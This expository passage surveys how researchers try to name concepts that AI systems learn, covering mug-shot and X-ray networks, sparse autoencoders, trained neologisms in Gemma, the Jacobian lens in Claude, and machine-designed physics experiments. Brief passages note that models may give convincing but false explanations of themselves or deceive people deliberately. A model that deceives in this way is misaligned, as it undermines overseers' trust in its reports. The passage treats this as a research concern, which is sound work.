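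These names capture only a small part of the signal. Grooming alone explains about 2.5 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, and adding it to the known features and human guesses raises the share explained from 22.3 to 23.6 per cent. Some of the rest may be error unrelated to judges, which names would not explain. Still, detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced. The difference for the network's own predictions was 20.4 points.

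Poor ratings are part of the reason. Two people who rated the same photograph for grooming agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14. For these results, Ludwig and Mullainathan averaged about 11 ratings per photograph, which gives a reliability of about 0.64 by the standard formula. Perfect ratings would raise the 2.5 per cent to about 4 per cent. People can evidently agree that grooming is what changes between two morphs even if they don't agree closely on who is well-groomed.

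### Whether the viewers only projected familiar words

People readily find meaning in ambiguous pictures. Viewers who expect criminals to look scruffy might well say "scruffy" whatever the morphs show. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore asked outsiders to interpret the morphs instead of doing it themselves, since a clever researcher might have had the same idea without any network. Research assistants who did not know the findings then sorted the answers into categories.

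The researchers also tested the procedure on a feature they already knew, age. When they morphed faces to look older without telling viewers what was changing, viewers picked the older face 97.8 per cent of the time, and 81.5 per cent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. So the method can convey a familiar property.

The agreement about grooming didn't depend on a few suggestive images either. When one viewer mentioned grooming, others who had seen mostly different pairs also mentioned it 31 per cent of the time, close to the 35 per cent among viewers generally. But shared stereotypes could also produce agreement, so this test alone is weak.

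In a better test, another 343 people rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. If the earlier viewers had only imagined the difference in grooming, the ratings should not have correlated with predictions the network made from pixels. The correlation hardly changed when the researchers controlled for gender, race, skin tone and the other known features. Attractiveness no longer correlated clearly with the predictions once they controlled for grooming, apparently because it had been a rough substitute for grooming.

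The second set of morphs gives another reason to doubt that the viewers only projected a stereotype. The researchers held grooming nearly constant in these morphs, and the viewers instead named a round face, which is not an obvious feature to associate with a lenient judge. The researchers also left 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the paper, then repeated the main analyses on them and got similar results.

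These tests show that the words describe something the network responds to, but not that they fit it exactly. "Well-groomed" may be the nearest familiar term for a property that some tidy faces have and others don't. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce entirely new concepts, because people have to supply the names. They give gravity and probability as examples of breakthroughs it could not have produced. What remains unnamed may therefore include features that people could name only after many more rounds of morphing, and perhaps some that no viewer would ever put into words.

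### Why a tidy face should matter

Once a feature has a name, researchers can vary it deliberately and test its effect, which they cannot do with "whatever the network uses". Public defenders and legal aid staff had not known that judges respond to grooming or heavy faces. To test these features, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked ordinary people to act as judges and gave them criminal records with mug shots randomly morphed to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. The participants were more likely to jail people whose faces were less well-groomed or less heavy.

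Random morphing rules out the explanation that untidy defendants had worse records. This reduces what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, but the participants were not judges, and a courtroom offers much more information than a photograph. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider proving that the features cause judges' decisions to be beyond the scope of their paper.

They also examined whether judges might be right to treat a face as a sign of risk. Among released defendants, the network's prediction was related to later arrests, but only about half as strongly as needed to explain the judges' behaviour. The researchers conclude that the judges are making a mistake, but only tentatively, because nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done and police may be influenced by faces too. They still don't know why a round face helps a defendant.

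### Race in X-rays

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, found a signal that they could not identify. The 2022 journal version is usually cited under Judy Gichoya's name. They trained networks to predict from medical images whether patients had described themselves as Black, White or, where there were enough data, Asian. Radiologists cannot do this. The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, and of 0.96 to 0.98 on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Networks also succeeded with scans of the chest, X-rays of the hand and neck and, less accurately, mammograms.

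Networks also learn the signal when they are trained for other tasks. Banerjee and colleagues took one network trained to detect disease and another trained to recognise images of the same patient, left what each had learned unchanged, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUCs were 0.86 and 0.83.

The researchers tested several plausible explanations by checking how well each suspected factor could predict race without the image, or how well the network predicted race after they removed that information.

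| Information available | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Chest X-rays without features of bone density | 0.94–0.96 |

None of these comes close to explaining the result. The researchers also cropped and blurred images, covered parts of them, and filtered out either fine detail or broad shading. The networks' performance held up across all regions of the body and all levels of detail.

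The methods that worked for retinas and faces are hard to apply to race in X-rays, perhaps because many faint differences are spread over the entire image and a viewer may have no single thing to notice. Delavari and colleagues could guess that vessels mattered because vessel-like shapes appeared in the altered images, and Ludwig and Mullainathan's viewers could name grooming because they had a word for what changed. Race is also a social category, as Banerjee and colleagues emphasise, so there is no reason to expect one anatomical feature behind it. A network could reach a high AUC by adding up many weak clues about patients' bodies, their circumstances and the way hospitals examine them.

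Later work partly supports the last of these possibilities. William Lotter reported in 2024 that the technical settings for taking and processing chest X-rays influence networks' predictions of race. Engineers can measure these settings even if a radiologist cannot see their effects. But the settings are only part of the explanation. The networks also worked well at unfamiliar hospitals, so any such settings would have to be related to race in a similar way at several institutions.

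Without an explanation, doctors have difficulty supervising systems that may use the signal. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a diagnostic network used race to misclassify every Black patient, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell. She could find the problem by comparing error rates between groups if someone had recorded the patients' race. She would then know that the network was unreliable for some patients, but not what in their X-rays caused the errors.

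## Concepts inside language models that people have no word for

Unlike an X-ray network, which can only return a score, a language model can answer in words when people ask what it is responding to. It may still compute properties of text that no ordinary word describes. It learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training rewards good predictions whether or not they depend on human categories.

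Some of these concepts are rather dull. To end a line in the right place, for example, a model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. People have no word for being about forty characters into a line because they seldom need one. Other concepts might be worth learning, like the ones that grandmasters studied, but somebody first has to find them in the model's activations.

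### Splitting activations into features

Single activations are hard to interpret because a model seems to represent far more concepts than it has activations, so each activation takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It learns a long list of directions, d₁ to dₙ, usually many more than there are activations, and rebuilds the activations as a sum,

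activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

in which almost all of the amounts a₁ to aₙ are zero. A common way to train it is to minimise the error of this sum plus a penalty on the total of the amounts. Researchers call each direction a feature, and say that it fires when its amount is above zero.

Suppose a model has two activations, 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly from 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 of the third. Training favours the smaller total amount, so it favours using 5 of (0.6, 0.8) alone over using 7 across the other two.

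Nothing in this procedure refers to human concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that somebody therefore has to name the features afterwards. Some are easy to name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) mentions features that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. But an autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers leave most of the naming to other language models.

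*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a typical procedure for labelling features. A language model reads the 40 excerpts in which a feature fired most strongly and writes a description of the feature. To test the description, a model uses it to judge which of 100 excerpts make the feature fire. Half of them do. Labelling and testing 540 features this way cost about $50.

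### How well the labels work

Labels are good predictors of when some features fire and poor predictors for others. There is no agreed figure for the share of features that are hard to label. That share depends on the score a label must reach, and a vague label can still score well.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features from two small language models, to which human experts had given only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. Some repetition is natural, since each model and layer may have its own feature for plurals. But if two features in the same layer fire on different plural nouns, the label doesn't distinguish them, even though it could still do well in a test against random text. The collection contains only features that the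 experts did label, so it can't show how many they were unable to label.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter test. It includes excerpts in which a similar feature fires but the one being described does not, so a description that fits both features scores lower. Two language models also take turns writing the descriptions and predicting from them.

Labels may also fail on unfamiliar text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A feature that tracks meaning should activate on the same sentence in either alphabet. Earlier work found that rewriting a language in Latin letters activated a largely different set of features, which gives some reason to doubt that features generally do this.

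A feature without a good label may not be a concept that people lack a word for. When researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start, some features reappear (stable features) and others do not (unstable features). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that labels predicted firing noticeably better for stable features. Among labels that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of those for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones. An unstable feature may be an accident of how one autoencoder divided up the activations, and if so, people may have little to learn from it. A stable feature that nobody could label would be a much better candidate for an unfamiliar concept.

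### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that human words are often the wrong labels for machine concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a machine concept that looks familiar probably isn't quite the human one. OpenAI once found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to think the activation matches their own idea of sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them to check. The same caution applies to "well-groomed", the word viewers used to describe the difference between morphed mug shots.

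New words would also make concepts easier to use. English speakers can combine "house" with other words, as in "houseboat", but this would be awkward if they had to describe a house each time. Words that stay in use also tend to have a helpful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little.

One objection is that people can describe anything in the words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may always be possible, so their case for new words is largely that they are convenient. They also accept that people can name a concept without understanding it. An example from Go gives the objection some support. Hewitt and colleagues cite AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line as a move whose general concept nobody yet understands, but players seem to have absorbed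 it without a new word, by changing their minds about an old kind of move.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses natural language autoencoders, which offer a way to test the reply. One network describes a model's activations in English, and another rebuilds the activations from that description. If the rebuilt activations are accurate, English was enough to carry the information. But a person who reads the description may not learn the same thing, because ordinary words could take on new meanings as the two networks train together.

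### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added new words to Gemma, a small open model from Google. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. For each new word, the researchers added a token whose embedding began as a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "accurate". They put the token in the gap in requests of the form "Give me a … answer" and paired these with answers that had some property, such as being one sentence long. Training changed only the new embedding, adjusting it until the requests made such answers likely.

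They then asked Gemma what the new word meant. Because a model can easily make up a definition, they checked each one by putting it into the request in place of the token and measuring its effect:

score = (result with the definition − ordinary result) ÷ (result in the training examples − ordinary result).

In an informal experiment, the researchers trained a token to produce one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack", which seemed unrelated, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The one-sentence training examples in their main experiment averaged 1.2 sentences, so the word closed 65 per cent of the gap (27.1 of 41.7 sentences). Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than the names of three ingredients and the instruction to repeat. The word also shortened answers from Gemini, a larger Google model, from a median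 of 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". Asking for "a record answer" did not shorten Gemma's answers at all, so the form of the request doesn't explain the effect. But "lack" may be less alien than it looks, since an English speaker could guess that "a lack answer" leaves things out. Both models come from Google, so other companies' models may respond differently.

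In the main experiment, Gemma also answered a questionnaire about each new word, and Gemini summarised Gemma's answers as an instruction. The table gives the scores for the new word, this instruction and the best one-word synonym.

| Property | New token | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
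| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The longer descriptions worked nearly as well as the tokens on average, but a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate definition. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, so the description could score higher than the token without having the same meaning. Some synonyms probably came from the word whose embedding the token started with. The token for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect.

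The check also doesn't involve a human learner. "Lack" passed it, but a person who read only the word would not have known it meant a short answer.

All seven properties were also easy to describe in English. To get closer to a machine concept, Hewitt and colleagues trained a token for answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. Requests with the token succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for requests that gave five examples instead. A new word can therefore control a property that is hard to describe, but this experiment did not test whether Gemma could explain it.

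In their earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate several of its own answers to each question, then trained a token on the contrast between the best and the worst. With the token in place of "good", Gemma answered a request for an "extremely good" recipe in effusive language and refused a request for an "extremely not good" one. A person could learn from this that Gemma rates refusals low. But the ratings differed only modestly, averaging 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

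In these experiments, a model could read the new word but could not write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers that let a model produce its new word, and uses a wider range of questions about what the word stands for. The method is meant to control unwanted traits, but it might also help a model use a new word in conversation with a person.

### Predicting a concept after a dialogue

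Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a test for human learners. A concept is a function f that takes an input x and the model's output y and returns a value,

c = f(x, y).

For example, x could be a question, y an answer to it, and c the model's verdict on whether the answer is good. The model first teaches the person the concept in a dialogue. The person then predicts the model's verdicts on new questions and answers, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct.

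The test needs carefully chosen items. If a model rates 80 out of 100 answers as good, someone who predicts "good" every time will score 80 per cent without having learned anything. This could easily happen with Gemma, which gives most answers 4 out of 5. A learner may also have picked up only a rough rule, such as that the model rates flowery language highly, so the items should include flowery answers that the model rates low. Even a perfect score would show only that the person can predict the model's ratings, which may themselves be wrong.

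Kim and colleagues report no trial with people, and their examples are hypothetical. The people who viewed morphed mug shots took a similar test, but they learned from feedback rather than dialogue.

Dialogue could help in ways that fixed examples, like those the grandmasters were given, cannot. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then choose suitable puzzles and answer the player's questions about them.

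The main difficulty is that models often can't explain their own behaviour. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers, who use their language fluently but struggle to state its rules. A model like this could easily give a convincing but false explanation, though the prediction test would probably expose it. Kim and colleagues think it may be better to inspect the internal workings of models that might deceive people deliberately. They also suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners while developing the method. However, as with AlphaZero's student network, success with a stand-in would not show that people can learn the concept.

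### What a model can put into words

Teaching by dialogue also depends on which of a model's internal representations it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Using a method they call the Jacobian lens, they calculated, for each token, which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later, on average over 1,000 prompts. The lens can reveal a word that a model is using but not saying. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens found "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

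Gurnee and colleagues then divided the activations that represent a whole concept into a part that a few of the lens's directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the activations. Yet when the model had secretly chosen a sport, for example, swapping this part for that of another sport moved the new sport into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

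The 93 per cent figure measures variance rather than the number of ideas, so it doesn't show that 93 per cent of what a model represents is beyond human words. Much of that variance may be routine information about grammar or position. Most sparse autoencoder features also lie largely outside the part the lens can read, and Gurnee and colleagues report that low-level features of this kind dominate among them.

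Some information that a model uses normally stays out of the readable part but appears there when a person asks about it. Claude could continue a passage and break the lines in about the right place without any number showing up in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where Claude broke the lines. However, the researchers already knew that line length mattered and had words to ask about it.

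The lens is also a poor tool for finding concepts without names, because it has one direction for each token. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend it to phrases. They sometimes see lists of words that make no sense to them, and cannot tell whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or something they have failed to recognise. Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

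### Whether concepts become clear and then alien

Chris Olah, who helped found this kind of research on neural networks, has conjectured that a model's concepts become easier for people to understand as it approaches human ability, because clear abstractions help it do well. On this view, the concepts become harder to understand once the model surpasses people, because it begins to use abstractions that people don't have. Evan Hubinger described the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and stressed that the post was his own interpretation.

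Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines learn to do things that people cannot. They reject the view that larger models will come to share all our concepts. Chess provides some support, since AlphaZero's match with Stockfish's threat scores first rose and then fell.

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn mostly from what people have written. They may therefore keep human concepts for longer, or build new ones out of familiar parts. Gurnee and colleagues found many readable words in Claude, which fits the idea that models keep human concepts. But their method reads only existing words, so it could hardly confirm that models build new concepts.

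A better test would be to train comparable sparse autoencoders on models of increasing strength and see whether the labels for stable features first improve and then get worse. Even then, the labels could get worse either because the concepts had become alien to people or because the models writing the labels were too weak to describe them.

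## Physics experiments and variables proposed by machines

Machine-designed physics experiments are easier to study than unfamiliar representations in language models. Physicists can calculate what every mirror and crystal does to light, whereas no theory predicts what those representations should be. Physicists can also use separate software to confirm that a machine's design works before they understand why. They then have to work out what idea, if any, the design contains.

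### A program that assembles experiments

In late 2013, the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna wanted to entangle three photons so that each could have the value 0, 1 or 2, but measurements would always find the same value for all three. Entangled photons share a single quantum state, so they cannot be fully described one at a time. According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* (2021), the team worked at the blackboard for weeks without success, so Krenn wrote a program, Melvin, which found a design within a few hours.

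Melvin arranges components such as crystals, beam splitters and holograms on a virtual optical table, largely at random, then calculates the resulting quantum state and checks it against the target. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) explains that Melvin improves on blind search by adding useful groups of components to its toolbox, so that it can use each group as a single part in later designs.

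In early 2016, one of Melvin's designs made no sense to Krenn. The program had two crystals, each of which could turn laser light into a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, meaning each photon had three possible values. Combining the pairs should have given at most nine dimensions, but the design exceeded that. Krenn first thought his program had a bug.

*Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) describes how the physicists worked out what was happening. They had assumed that each crystal would produce one photon pair. The design also used the cases in which one crystal produced both pairs and the other none, combining all these possibilities in a single quantum state. To isolate the principle, the physicists let Melvin use several crystals with overlapping paths but took away its beam splitters. It still found highly entangled states. They then restricted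 it to photons with only two possible values, and the resulting design was simple enough for them to understand.

### Entanglement by path identity

The principle is to line up two crystals so that photons from the first travel along exactly the same paths as photons from the second. It is then impossible to tell which crystal a detected pair came from, and the pair is in a superposition of having come from each. If one crystal makes horizontally polarised pairs and the other makes vertically polarised pairs, the result is a superposition of "both horizontal" and "both vertical". The photons are then entangled, although neither crystal produces entangled pairs by itself.

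Part of this was already known. Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel overlapped photon paths in 1991, and many laboratories already used a pair of crystals to entangle two photons. Krenn and colleagues recognised that the crystal pair was the simplest case of a much more general technique. They then designed experiments for more photons and more dimensions, and suggested using the same principle with trapped ions and superconducting circuits. Physicists in Vienna later reported a laboratory version in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019).

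This is good evidence of understanding, because the physicists explained the odd design, connected it to what they already knew and applied the idea to new problems without the program. Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum physicist who was not involved, told Scientific American that to his knowledge nobody had thought of this generalisation in the intervening decades, and that perhaps nobody ever would have.

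### Reading an idea from a graph

Krenn and his colleagues later found that they could draw such experiments as graphs, or points joined by lines. Each point represents a path to a detector. Each line represents a crystal that can send one photon down each of the two paths the line joins.

One setup has four paths, a, b, c and d, and four crystals. Crystals ac and bd make horizontally polarised (H) photon pairs, and crystals ab and cd make vertically polarised (V) pairs. The laser is so weak that the crystals very rarely make more than two pairs at once, and the physicists keep only the events in which all four detectors register a photon.

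| Crystals that fire | Photons in a, b, c, d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ac and bd | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Kept: HHHH |
| ab and cd | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Kept: VVVV |
| ac and ab | 2, 1, 1, 0 | Discarded |
| ac and cd | 1, 0, 2, 1 | Discarded |
| bd and ab | 1, 2, 0, 1 | Discarded |
| bd and cd | 0, 1, 1, 2 | Discarded |

If one crystal fires twice, two detectors register nothing, so those events drop out as well. The final state is therefore

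(HHHH + VVVV) ÷ √2.

A perfect matching is a set of lines that touches every point exactly once, and each perfect matching in the graph gives one term of the state. Someone who knows this can predict the effects of changing the design. Without crystal bd, ac is no longer part of a perfect matching, so the term HHHH disappears and the photons are no longer entangled. Adding crystals ad and bc, and replacing polarisation with a property of light that has three possible values, gives a third matching and a third term. De Regt wants people to recognise qualitative consequences like these without exact calculation.

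The graph also reveals a mistake in the 2016 paper. Krenn and colleagues proposed entangling six photons in five dimensions with 15 crystals, one for every pair of paths, divided into five sets of three. Each set is a perfect matching, but six points have 15 perfect matchings. Crystals ab, ce and df come from three different sets and still send one photon down every path, so they add an unwanted term. The physicists understood the technique well enough to extend it, but they extended it to a case where it doesn't work. Four paths don't cause this problem because they have only three matchings, all of which the design uses.

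Melvin's successor, Theseus, works with graphs from the start. It gives each line an adjustable weight, and *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) explains that it improves the weights step by step instead of searching at random. It then deletes lines until removing another would spoil the state. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that de Regt's criterion led Krenn's group to build Theseus this way, so that people could apply its solutions elsewhere. The group had usually needed weeks to understand one of Melvin's designs, but could usually understand one from Theseus at once. In one case, Theseus solved a problem for photons with two possible values, and the group saw how the solution worked and generalised it to more values. This is the group's own account, and its members already had years of practice with such designs.

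Graphs don't always make a design obvious. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025) describes a design by a later program, PyTheus, for entangling photons that have never interacted. It looked nothing like the standard method from 1993, and Krenn was convinced that it was wrong. His team found that the design used ideas from another area, multiphoton interference, and confirmed the design mathematically. In December 2024, a group led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that the experiment worked.

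### Better detectors for gravitational waves

Krenn then worked with two members of LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves. These ripples in space-time slightly change the relative lengths of LIGO's two four-kilometre arms, and laser light travelling along the arms reveals the change. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for more sensitive detector layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal version 2025).

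The researchers started with a grid of cells, each containing a beam splitter or a one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror almost perfectly transparent effectively removes it, so their program, Urania, could change the layout by gradually adjusting numbers such as a mirror's transparency. A five-by-five grid has up to 463 of these adjustable numbers. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

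The researchers compared the designs with Voyager, a proposed successor to LIGO's present detectors, after optimising more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target. A design that beats this version must therefore have a better layout, not just better settings.

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Better designs | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose detector | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
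| Mergers of early black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

The designs add up to 59, although the paper usually gives the total as 50. The gains in sensitivity peak at particular frequencies, and on average the best supernova design is only 1.6 times as sensitive and the best neutron-star design 4.1 times. Even so, a detector 4.1 times as sensitive can observe events 4.1 times as far away, and therefore in about 69 times the volume of space.

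All these gains come from simulations, and the main comparison leaves out the thermal vibration of the mirrors' coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for three simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities, so they lengthened the cavities and optimised the designs again. The all-purpose design still needs better coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies. Rana Adhikari gave Quanta Magazine a much smaller figure for the present observatory. He thought it would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive if its builders had known the program's ideas.

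### How much people can explain

The paper explains three of the 59 designs in detail. Like most of the designs the team examined, the all-purpose one feeds each arm from its own laser, whereas LIGO splits a single laser between the arms. The two lasers are exactly out of step. If a mirror closes one of the two outputs where the arms meet, the laser light cancels at the other output and gravitational-wave signals add up there. Because the team understood this, they could predict that maintaining the timing between two lasers would be difficult, and suggest splitting one laser close to the corner instead.

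The supernova design includes a short cavity between two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. To find out what this cavity did, the team repeated the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot push. The comparison showed that the light's pressure on the mirrors made the signal about a thousand times stronger but increased the noise only slightly. Physicists had already used this effect, called an optical spring, in the standard layout, and the new design generalises it.

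The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three, and the team gave up half its sensitivity to get a simpler version. They can explain the simpler version, but their explanation doesn't cover what made the original twice as sensitive.

Krenn and Champion are more pessimistic. They write that after half a year of analysis, the team could calculate what the detectors would do but "failed to understand why they worked". The essay is about the overall idea behind the designs, while the paper mainly identifies what each part does, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The team understands a good deal about why three designs work, though some of that understanding is partial, and it understands little about the subject as a whole.

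Even the existing explanations may not be final. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that it took months to make sense of one design, which was probably using a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. The paper attributes the all-purpose design's low noise to a method of this kind. *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Caltech Experimental Gravity, a group that includes Adhikari, instead attributes the same design's success to internal recycling of the signal, which widens the range of frequencies. The paper deserves more trust because it supports its account with calculations of how noise reaches the detector.

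The detectors are probably harder to understand than Melvin's experiments because they depend so heavily on exact numbers. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) observes that searching among distinct layouts often produces results that people can interpret. In the graph above, a crystal is either present or absent, and two crystals account for each term. In a detector, light passes through the same parts many times, and the effect of one mirror depends on many other lengths and reflectivities.

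Krenn and Champion argue that any machine design better than the best human ones must contain new ideas that people can learn from. But a design could also be better because of many small advantages that have little in common. The two-laser layout recurs in most of the designs examined, so people can learn at least that idea from them, though some designs may not contain any such idea.

### Variables for a double pendulum

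The detector team knew which physical quantities mattered. In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University had a program choose the quantities. They gave it videos of moving objects but no information about physics. One network learned to predict the next frames by first encoding the current frames as a short list of numbers. The researchers then estimated how many variables the list really contained and trained a second network to reduce it to about that many. They called the results neural state variables.

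A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, has four variables: the angle of each arm and the speed at which each angle is changing. The program's estimate of the number of variables was about 4.7. Such estimates can be fractional because they depend on how closely the data points lie together. With d variables, doubling the search distance around a point should give about 2ᵈ times as many neighbours, which is 16 times as many for four variables and about 26 times as many for 4.7.

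Chen and colleagues compared the program's variables for the double pendulum with every familiar quantity they could think of, including speeds and energies. Two variables roughly matched the angles of the arms, but nothing matched the other two well. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but not the same ones.

This doesn't mean that the program had found unknown physics. An ordinary pendulum has two variables, its angle θ and its angular speed ω. Suppose, in suitable units, that a program uses these instead:

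u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω.

Since θ = (u + v)/2 and ω = (u − v)/2, the new pair contains exactly the same information and predicts the motion just as well. The same is true of any transformation that one can reverse. If F is the rule that takes the present variables x to the next ones, and h turns x into new variables y, then the rule for the new variables is

next y = h(F(h⁻¹(y))).

There are infinitely many choices of h, and training that rewards only accurate prediction does not favor the one used in textbooks. A researcher who compares u with the angle and then with the speed will find an imperfect match both times, even though u and v together contain the same information as the angle and speed.

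A better test is whether one can calculate all four textbook variables from the neural ones together. If so, the program has described known physics in unfamiliar terms. People would still have good reason to prefer the textbook variables, because the equations of motion are usually much simpler in them. The program estimated about 24 variables for the flames in a fireplace, and there is no textbook set to compare those with.

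### Instrument, source of inspiration or agent

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, which Krenn and other colleagues published in 2022, describes three roles for AI in science. As an instrument, it shows people things they could not otherwise observe. As a source of inspiration, it produces something surprising from which people develop an idea. As an agent of understanding, it grasps the idea itself and can explain it to others. An article from the Max Planck Society presents these roles as levels of difficulty. Chen's program is mainly an instrument, whereas Melvin and Urania are sources of inspiration.

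Other physicists doubt that such programs have gone further. Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University told Scientific American in 2021 that the programs were still far from having truly new ideas or concepts, and Steinberg called them "just amazing tools". This is compatible with path identity, since Melvin produced only a design and people formed the concept. Isaac Tamblyn doubts that people have learned much from AI's results. Beisbart quotes him as saying, "I'm not sure I got a general understanding from it". His doubt seems fair for the pendulum and most of the detectors, but it is less convincing for path identity, which physicists have since used in many experiments that Melvin never proposed.

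For the third role, Krenn et al. (2022) propose a teaching test. A machine explains a scientific theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the student and the machine separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations in a range of situations, the machine counts as understanding the theory. A language model could perhaps pass with a textbook theory by repeating explanations that people wrote. To test whether the model can teach an idea of its own, the referee would have to choose one that nobody has explained yet.

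Krenn and Champion concede that the test is impractical on a large scale. They want researchers to build a "Teacher AI" that would answer questions, set exercises and run physics simulations, but they had seen no practical effort to build one. Its exchanges with students would resemble the dialogue that Kim and colleagues proposed for language models, but a simulator could also check what both the teacher and the student say. The unexplained detector designs would suit a first trial, since they are public and anyone can simulate them with open-source software.

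## Two short machine proofs in algebra: the Robbins problem and Wolfram's axiom

Physicists can simulate Urania's detectors accurately without knowing why most of them work so well. Similarly, a person can check every step of a mathematical proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true, even though each step gives a reason for accepting the result. Philosophers began to argue about machine proofs because of one that was too long for anyone to check by hand. Two later results in algebra are more puzzling, because a patient reader can follow their proofs.

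### The four-colour dispute

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. If some map needed five, there would have to be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries, at least one of which must occur in that smallest map. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that any map needing five colours and containing it could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needed five. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

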